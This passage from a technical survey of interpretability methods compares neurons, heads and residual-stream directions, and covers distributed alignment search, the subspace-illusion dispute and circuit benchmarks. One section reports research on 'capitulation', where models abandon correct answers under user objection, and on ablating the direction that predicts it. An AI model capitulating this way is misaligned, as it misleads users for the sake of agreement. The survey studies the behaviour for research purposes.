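The method worked best when it blocked gradients through the MLPs between two neurons, so that each edge measured only the direct effect of one neuron on the other. Circuits with about 100,000 edges recovered over 80% of the behaviour. The paper says this is 10% of the candidate edges, but it also gives a maximum of 500,000 candidates per sentence, which would make it at least 20%. Either way, the circuit has too many edges for anyone to read one by one. Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons as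 a limitation, and suggest grouping neurons automatically and improving their descriptions.

### The state-capital circuit

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced this behaviour in one of their own models using learned features. Arora and colleagues used 50 such questions to look for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

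They scored neurons using RelP without counterfactuals, with the sum of the five highest logits as the metric, and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many positions. The metric may be one reason these neurons were always active, since raising all the likely answers together increases a sum of logits but not a logit difference.

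The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, which they called "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). The groups match the categories from Anthropic's study.

I think the match is weak evidence, since the categories were already known and the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit. A search of 257 descriptions for Texas, states and capitals would probably find some matches. Some of the neurons also fit their categories loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words ending in "un".

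The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. However, they chose the factor separately for each group, so each group had more than one chance to succeed. Scaling random sets of the other 234 neurons in the same way would show how often scaling a group changes the answer regardless of its label.

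The most convincing result comes from one neuron in layer 23, the highest-scoring in the "say a capital" group. Its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. The researchers scaled it by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions, and on most of them they could change the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas" in the Dallas question). This result does not depend on how they sorted the other 22 neurons. It also suggests that the model identifies the state on the way to its answer, because it outputs the state when the last step fails.

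Their study of addition has a better control against seeing patterns that aren't there. They gave the model 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and looked for neurons whose scores predicted the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron separated sums ending in that digit from all the others with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, where 0.5 is guessing. One neuron reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1. They then ran the same search for remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, no neuron did much better than guessing, so the search does not find a neuron for every pattern. The automatic descriptions were again of little help. For example, the description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 was about years and US presidents.

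### Joining neurons to an attention head

The agreement experiment left out the head that carries the subject's number to the verb. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) identify it in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" in Pythia 1B, a 16-layer model, and described a circuit of 18 neurons and one head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. Head 7 in layer 13 moves this number information to the last token, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb.

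They measured the circuit in two ways, with G as the average log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. In the untouched model G was 3.48. Mean-ablating the circuit lowered it to 0.76, so

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 0.78

They also replaced the circuit's values with those from the sentence with the other number ("The keys to the cabinet"). If the circuit carried all the information about number, G would go to −3.48. It went to −2.29, so

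sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83

This sufficiency is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The rest of the model keeps working normally, whereas a test of faithfulness would ablate it.

The head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, and including the neurons adds 11 and 15 percentage points. These gains understate the neurons' role, because much of what the ten early neurons contribute passes through the head and counts towards its score. A researcher who looked only at heads would have found a large part of this circuit with a single unit, but wouldn't have learned where the head's information came from or what happened to it afterwards.

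Yao and colleagues found that a whole attention head was a larger unit than necessary. They used a trained search to find the one direction in the head's 256-dimensional output that best controls the verb. That direction had a necessity of 71% and a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than the whole head, while the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

The neurons' roles are fairly clear. The ten at the subject detect plurals. They activate strongly on plural nouns, and about as much on singular nouns as on non-nouns. Of the eight at the end, some promote the right verb and others work against it.

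As with the state capitals, the researchers built this circuit partly by hand. They took high-scoring neurons from RelP, added a few found by another method, and pruned the resulting 21 to 18. The manual selection matters less here because they tested the finished circuit on new material. On 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%, close to the figures for the original template. It also worked across relative clauses, but failed on templates with an added adverb.

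They do not present it as the complete mechanism. It leaves out a weaker head in layer 15, neurons that act at the preposition, and the layer 0 MLP, which may be where the model first computes the subject's number. Ablating that MLP damages everything, so its role in agreement is hard to isolate.

The circuit also describes the model at only one point in training. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000, and at that point two heads in layer 15 carried grammatical number. The head in layer 13 took over later, while accuracy stayed high. In most of the ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the number of neurons needed at the subject fell after the model had learned the task. Small neuron circuits may therefore be more typical of well-trained models than of models in general.

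Emotional language, like agreement, has a mixed circuit. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons and heads that produce it in Llama 3.2 3B. Ablating the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the model's internal representation of an emotion, and ablating up to 128 had little further effect. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers ranked neurons by how strongly each one writes along an emotion direction and used the same direction to measure the effect of ablation.

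### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits have to be simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to just a few coordinates of the residual stream.

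Their nodes are smaller than heads. Each node is one neuron, one coordinate inside an attention head, or one coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The stream has a privileged basis here because rotating it would make zero weights nonzero. In an ordinary transformer the stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates would make poor nodes.

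"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studied 20 simple tasks, mean-ablating everything outside each circuit. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Part of the difference may come from counting edges, because every neuron in a dense model connects to every coordinate of the residual stream.

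The best example is a circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, so a person can check all of it, which is harder with 257 neurons and their descriptions. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

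A second circuit, which one model uses to close nested lists, estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. On harder tasks, their nodes are still partly polysemantic. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies weights instead of nodes and finds that many of the nonzero weights in a sparse model can be interpreted individually, unlike those in the dense model it used for comparison. Most people who need to analyse a model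 have a dense one, so they need to know how far the results on agreement extend.

### Beyond templates

Agreement may be an unusually easy case for neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They scored neurons on ten million pieces of ordinary text, grouped those that repeatedly scored highly together, and tested the groups on new text. A group explains a layer's contribution to a prediction if ablating the group changes the prediction a lot and ablating nearly all the layer's other neurons changes it only a little.

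A group of only six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Keeping only these six and four always-active neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, left most predictions almost unchanged. The six are largely redundant, so ablating any one has almost no effect.

Overall, though, groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of the new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Grammar accounted for 15.3% of the texts covered, and retrieval and computation for 2.9%. The share of behaviour that depends on few neurons could be higher, since the method covers only the last token and misses anything that spans several positions. Still, the 200-neuron circuit for agreement is not a good reason to expect one that small for an arbitrary behaviour.

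*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) covers harder tasks and larger models, scoring neurons on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, but by only 2.5% on different kinds of task. The effect was much weaker for social reasoning, at 7.9%. The neurons selected this way clearly matter more for some tasks than for others, but the results don't show that they are enough to perform the task. Also, 0.1% of the neurons in a large model is still a lot to interpret.

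### Are neurons polysemantic after all?

Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier work focused too much on what makes a neuron fire and too little on what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the text it fires on, this neuron would look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

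If this is right, polysemanticity is less of an obstacle to circuits than it seemed. A circuit describes what a neuron does on a particular set of inputs, where the neuron usually has one meaning even if it has others elsewhere. But the researcher has to interpret the neuron on the task's inputs rather than rely on a general description.

The number of neurons may prove the more lasting problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse and easy to describe. They measured sparsity in one model, where keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the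 largest, but their number grew about twentyfold.

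## Residual-stream directions as units

The residual stream has no privileged basis, unlike an MLP's hidden activations, so researchers must choose or learn directions before using them as units.

### What single coordinates miss

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of a variable that single coordinates hide. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

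h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The hidden layer has no activation function, so, like the residual stream, it has no privileged basis.

Suppose a researcher tests whether h₁ stores the first input by running the network on (0, 1), where the answer is "false", and replacing h₁ with its value on (1, 1). If h₁ did store the first input, the answer would become "true". But h₁ only rises from −0.34 to 0.60, so the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer stays "false".

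The same replacement along the direction (0.94, 0.34) does change the answer, because the projection onto this direction is exactly the first input, which the network stores across two coordinates. The hidden vector becomes (0.60, 1.28), and its sum of 1.88 is above 1.8.

### Ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations over inputs with some property, subtracts the average over inputs without it, and scales the result to length 1. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 0), the difference is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.89, 0.45). This requires labelled examples but no training, but the direction also picks up anything else that differs between the two groups. If the plural sentences in a dataset are also longer, the "plural" direction will partly encode length.

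Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. But a direction with little variance can affect the model's output more than one with a lot, so the top components may not matter for the task.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn without labels, and the researcher selects from the thousands of directions they produce. Pretrained SAEs exist for some open models, which saves a lot of compute. But if an SAE reconstructs the relevant part of an activation badly, none of its features will capture that part.

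Singular vectors come from the model's weights alone. A head's output and value matrices together form one matrix, which singular value decomposition writes as a sum:

W_O W_V = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term takes the stream's projection onto vₖ, multiplies it by σₖ, and writes the result along uₖ. A head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, so it has at most 64 such terms, few enough to score one by one. The terms show which directions the head can read from and write to, but not which ones it uses on a given task.

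If part of the circuit is already known, a gradient can give the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used this method for the Mary and John task in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They took the difference between the name movers' attention scores for the two names and computed its gradient with respect to the residual stream after layer 8, just before the name movers read it. This gives the direction that shifts attention between the names most strongly.

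### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, trains directions to have a particular effect on the output. The researcher first writes down a causal model, a short program that might describe what the network does. For the Mary and John task, the program could find out whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, and then output the name in the other position. To look for the position variable in the network, the researcher then proceeds as follows:

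1. Choose a place in the network and a number of dimensions k, and start with k random perpendicular directions.
2. Take an original input and a source input, and use the causal model to work out what the answer should be if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the network on the original input, replacing its projections onto the k directions with those from the source.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that the network gives the answer from step 2.

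If V is the matrix whose columns are the k directions, x the original activation and x_s the source activation, step 3 computes

x′ = x + V Vᵀ(x_s − x)

With k = 1, this is the formula for setting one projection to a chosen value. For example, the original might begin "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and the source "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". The repeated name is second in the original and first in the source, so after the swap the network should predict the second name in the original, "John".

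The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model produce the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable would mean that all possible interventions have the same effect on both, though in practice researchers can only test a sample. The search also needs a value for k, the number of dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) trains a mask to determine k instead of setting it by hand. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which any invertible function can replace the rotation and a leftover subspace holds activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

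Even perfect accuracy doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words, with 100% accuracy. But this subspace consisted of two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the subspace could pass the test by representing only the words' identities. In another network, which checked whether objects in a sequence were equal, the subspace for equality could not be split into the objects' identities, so that network does seem to represent equality itself.

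### MIB's causal-variable track

Mueller and colleagues compared these kinds of direction in a separate track of MIB that tests how well a method locates a given causal variable in a hidden vector. For multiple-choice questions, their causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The counterfactual questions change the position, the letters or both.

Suppose the original question labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the counterfactual labels them W to Z and the second is right. Swapping the position variable should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the original, while swapping the answer variable should make it answer "X". Swapping the whole vector changes both variables at once, so one of the two tests must fail.

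MIB includes only questions that the model answers correctly. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best. They compared DAS with masks trained to select coordinates, principal components or features from public SAEs, and with swapping the whole vector. The masks are trained on the same causal model as DAS, but they can only choose among fixed directions. These are the accuracies, in percent, for Gemma 2 2B on ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions:

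| Method | Answer, mean over layers | Answer, best layer | Position, mean over layers | Position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Masked coordinates | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Masked principal components | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Masked SAE features | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
| Whole vector | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

DAS has the highest averages, but at the best layer for the answer variable it does worse than swapping the whole vector, which is always right there. At that layer, probably little in the stream except the answer still affects the output, so there is little to separate it from. The position variable is a harder test, and DAS also does best at the best layer for that variable.

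The pattern holds across the MIB benchmark. With scores averaged across layers, DAS scored highest or tied for highest in 17 of the 18 combinations of task, model and variable that MIB scores by accuracy. SAE features beat plain coordinates in only one of 16 combinations, by one percentage point, and tied in another. Similarly, SAE features had no advantage over MLP neurons in the agreement circuits, but both results depend on the particular SAEs used.

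Coordinates could do this well even if none of them means anything individually, because a mask can select hundreds of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates. Swapping that many transfers much of any direction spread over them, along with a lot of other information. The result shows that a group of coordinates can contain the variable, but not that a single coordinate is a sensible unit.

No method could locate certain variables, such as the carried 1 in a sum. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Gemma's scores on this task were at chance, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52% with DAS. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may store it non-linearly.

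Scores on RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities, are also easy to misread, because half of the prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change. A subspace with no effect would therefore score about 50%, and DAS averaged only 54% for the country variable in Llama.

#### Non-linear projections

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report higher scores from a competition built on MIB. The only team in this track added non-linear functions to DAS during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler version, which applies a single squashing function, raised the average on RAVEL from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. A version with a small MLP did about as well. The gains on multiple-choice questions were at most four points, and there was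 no gain on the carried 1.

A flexible enough function may itself compute the variable instead of reading it from the model. For example, if the stream stores only the digits 7 and 5, a small network could compute from them that the sum needs a carry, and a swap based on its result might look like evidence that the model has a carry variable. Arad and colleagues therefore ask for more controls. The version with the MLP uses it only in training, and the simpler version performed equally well, so most of the gain may not depend on this flexibility, though neither fact rules the problem out.

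### The subspace illusion

Even a linear search can go wrong, because a trained direction may change the model's behaviour in the intended way through a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show how it works.

Suppose one part of a model has an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 if Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 if John does, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, and changing it would change the answer, but it is 0 on every real sentence. This part of the model therefore contributes nothing to the task. Now patch from a Mary-first sentence, with activation (1, 0), into a John-first sentence, with activation (−1, 0):

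| What is patched | Result | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None, because nothing reads it |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None, because it is 0 in both sentences |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | The answer changes |

In the last row, the two projections are 0.71 and −0.71. The patch adds their difference, 1.41, times the direction. This product is (1, 1), so the patch turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The projections onto this diagonal direction differ between the sentences only because of the unread coordinate, but the patch affects the answer only by changing the other coordinate, which never varies. The DAS training objective depends only on the model's output, so it doesn't discourage this combination.

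MLP blocks can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, the output projection maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so the hidden vector can vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for name position in the layer 8 MLP at the last token, and in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

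The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit. The last column gives the reduction after removing the part of the trained direction that does not affect later computation. For the residual stream, this is the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

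| Location | Whole vector | Trained direction | Trained direction, unread part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, hidden activations | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the MLP direction has a large effect, even though swapping the entire MLP activation slightly helps the right answer. Most of the effect disappears when the unread part of the direction is removed. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch is poor evidence that the trained MLP represents the names' position.

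The direction in the residual stream passes the same tests. The S-inhibition heads write along it, and it is close to the gradient direction (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors). Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it. An MLP lies on a side branch, so the real signal can bypass it while a patch creates a second signal.

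#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next layer, so a good direction may have a component along them. In their view, a test that removes this component can reject a correct direction.

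Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' original paper to show that the test can reject a direction the paper treats as real. The network has hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the real carrier of x and the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ as illusory, although patching either one from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5. The test removes the part of a direction that the output does not read, which for h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test would reject h₃.

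However, (0, 0.4, 0.2) does not have length 1, and patching with a vector that is too short understates the effect. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the real carrier passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it removes the illusion in this network.

Rescaling does not fix the test, because the illusory direction then passes too. The network has a single output, so all directions become the same once the unread part is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call its labels artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so directions there can still differ after the unread part is removed.

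Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP made the model switch to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that a percentage change in the logit difference can mislead. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference has halved but the answer has not changed. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit usually has several contributors, so three components with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer. Whichever metric one prefers, it is hard to see why one direction in the MLP should matter so much when the whole MLP does not, unless the patch creates the effect.

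Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change the facts GPT-2 XL gives, for example to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to force one particular answer, so we may learn nothing from it about how the model recalls facts. This objection does not apply to the name-position experiment, where the test sentences had new names and templates.

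The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues reproduced the comparison, finding an accuracy of 70% in the stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The groups still disagree about whether a direction is informative if it works by producing activations that no input would cause. Someone who only wants to control the model may not care, but it matters for attribution because the score would credit a part of the model that contributes nothing. It is therefore worth also patching the whole component and checking whether the patched activations fall within their normal range.

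### Directions inside heads

A direction can also divide a head into smaller units or combine several heads into one unit. Wu and colleagues looked for name position in the attention layer just before the MLP. A single direction across the outputs of all the heads reached about 48% accuracy, but no direction within a single head scored above 0%. Leaving out head 6 or head 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads, lowered accuracy the most, but these two heads together reached less than 20%.

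Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across heads. The zeros are partly due to the metric, though, because a head that supplies a fifth of the signal may never change the answer on its own.

MIB avoids this problem on the same task by measuring the error in the predicted logit difference. Mueller and colleagues tried to separate the position of the repeated name from its identity in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. The best assignment of whole heads used three for position and one for identity, with mean squared errors of 2.26 and 2.67. DAS directions within the heads lowered these errors to 1.93 and 2.19. Whole heads therefore partly separate the two signals, and directions separate them somewhat better.

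*Beyond Components* divides heads into their singular directions. It applies singular value decomposition to the query-key and output-value matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to the MLP matrices, then learns a mask to choose which directions to keep.

On the Mary and John task, the mask kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On a pronoun task, it kept about 3%, and accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. The paper also describes the loss on a third task, comparing numbers, as minimal, but the exact-match score was only 0.33. Small sets of directions can thus preserve some behaviours much better than others.

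The paper then examines head 9.6, one of the name movers. Along one of its directions, activations averaged +3.52 for names and −4.44 for action words such as "went" and "gave". A second direction responded more strongly to names than to function words, often most strongly at the first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. Ablating the whole head would combine the effects of all three.

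These labels come from activations on sentences of one type, and the paper acknowledges that it has not established the causal role of each direction. The singular vectors may also be the wrong way to divide the head, since they depend only on its weights. The direction that Yao and colleagues trained inside their agreement head is stronger evidence for a unit smaller than a head, because they tested its effect on the verb. The best causal evidence in *Beyond Components* comes from directions that favour "he" or "she", where changing a single number reversed the model's choice of pronoun.

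### Looking in heads for a signal missing from the stream

If a search of the residual stream finds nothing, the signal may still be present in individual heads. The stream adds up the outputs of many components, so variation from the others can mask one head's contribution. Aamir and Bin Adil tested this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026). They studied capitulation, where a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects with a remark such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

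One study tested eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 568 trivia questions. For questions on which a model changed its answer after some objections and kept it after others, the study computed the difference between the mean activations before a change and the mean activations before a kept answer. It then tested how well this direction predicted the outcome on held-out questions, and required an AUC of at least 0.70, a threshold set in advance.

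None of the five models below 7 billion parameters reached the threshold in the residual stream. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.778, Qwen2.5 14B 0.720 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.710. Ablating the direction at every layer of Qwen 7B lowered the capitulation rate from 17.8% to 13.0% (95% confidence interval for the change, −8.3 to −1.2 percentage points). The same ablation had no detectable effect in Llama 8B (+1.4 points) or in Qwen 1.5B (−2.1 points), where the direction had not reached the threshold.

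Aamir and Bin Adil infer that the AUC predicts whether a direction matters causally. Three models are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the interval for Qwen 1.5B, −5.9 to +2.1, includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. They did not run the ablation on Qwen 14B, which would have been a useful fourth case.

The head search repeated the procedure on every head, up to 1,920 in one model. In seven of the eight models, the best head had a higher AUC than the stream. But with so many candidates, some head will look good by luck. To correct for this, Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled the outcomes 200 times, recorded the best head's score each time, and required a head's score on the real outcomes to beat 95% of these scores.

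In four of the five smaller models, no head passed the criterion. In the fifth, Qwen 3B, three heads passed, and the best scored 0.706 against a threshold of 0.700. The three were in layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36, which looks more like noise than a circuit. So in the smaller models, where the residual stream had no signal, the search of heads found no convincing one either. In the three larger models, between 4 and 12 heads passed this criterion, but all three models failed a further one that Aamir and Bin Adil now consider unsuitable for heads.

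Some of the signal in the larger models may come from the wording of the objections. In Qwen 7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer exceeded their individual chance thresholds, although heads that early can hardly encode whether the model is about to give in. Each model was given every question once with each type of objection, so whenever it gave in once and resisted once on the same question, the two objections were of different types.

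An earlier study reported that sycophancy can be read from individual heads, but it used different prompts and token positions, and Aamir and Bin Adil say they cannot explain the disagreement from their data. Their search only read from the heads and did not ablate any, so a head could still contribute to capitulation through a signal that a difference of means does not pick up.

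## Testing attribution against circuits known in advance

Attribution methods are hard to check because nobody knows the full circuit of even a small language model. Researchers have often used the heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small as a reference circuit. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tested this circuit by replacing each component's output with its value on another sentence. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP block's output changed the answer 99.9% of the time. The reference circuit omits this block because Wang and colleagues did not study it, so a method that correctly reports the block would get a lower score.

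The alternative is to choose a circuit first and build a transformer around it.

### Compiling a program

Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a program into transformer weights that carry it out. The researcher writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. One program outputs, at every position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The compiled model has two layers with one head each. The first MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and the head in the second layer averages these marks. The other head and the other MLP block do nothing, so the researcher knows in advance which components matter.

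Compiled models don't look much like trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. A method that kept every component with a nonzero output might do well on them but be useless on GPT-2. Tracr's developers tried compressing the residual stream to make the models more realistic, but components that output zero before compression still output zero afterwards.

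### Training a network to keep the circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore use the compiled model as a template, and train a second, more ordinary transformer to reach the same answers by the same route. They assign each head and MLP block in the template to one in the same layer of the new network, which also has spare heads that stay outside the circuit. Let P(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on an original input b when part V takes the value it has on a source input s. If T is the template, N the new network and π(V) the part of N assigned to V, the first loss is

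L_interchange = Σ Loss( P(T, b, s, V), P(N, b, s, π(V)) )

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and Loss is cross-entropy or squared error. The loss is zero when every patch has the same effect on both models. This method fixes the variable's location and changes the network, whereas distributed alignment search uses the same kind of patch to find the variable's location in a fixed network.

This loss alone is not enough, because it never patches anything outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2 and has only one node in its circuit. For example, suppose the nodes are A = 3x, B = x and C = −x, the output is A + B + C + 2, and the circuit is A alone. For x = 1 the output is 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5, which is correct. Patching A with its value for x = 5 gives 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, which matches the template's output, so the interchange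 loss is zero. But patching B with its value for x = 5 gives 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9, so B affects the output even though it is outside the circuit and should have no effect.

Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss to prevent this:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, P(N, b, s, U) )

U is a part outside the circuit and y_b is the right output for b. In the example, patching B should have left the output at 5, so the loss penalises the 9 and pushes B towards a value that doesn't depend on x. A third loss compares the network's unpatched output to the right output.

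The strict loss worked as intended. Parts outside the circuit often had large effects in networks trained without it, but in networks trained with it, Gupta and colleagues found no outside part that changed more than 9% of a model's outputs. In 13 of the 17 models they examined, the figure was zero to two decimal places. The new networks' weights were also distributed much more like an ordinary network's than the weights of Tracr networks are.

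But the loss patches only one part outside the circuit at a time. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all the outside parts together, some models became much less accurate, mainly those that output a number rather than a category. They put this down to the strict tolerance for numbers (an error of 0.05 counts as wrong) and to the unfamiliar activations that a large ablation produces. Even so, the circuit may not be able to do the task alone, though most people would take "known circuit" to mean that it can.

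### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 have circuits taken from programs, and the other has a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared attribution methods on the 16 main models.

The methods were scored by edge AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. If a method scores two true edges 0.9 and 0.3, and three other edges 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the true edge has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

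One of the methods, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and permanently removing the edge if the output hardly changes. It therefore tests each edge in a model that has already lost others. If two edges can each supply the answer, ACDC removes the first one it tests and keeps the second because the output now depends on it, whereas ordinary patching would give both a score of zero.

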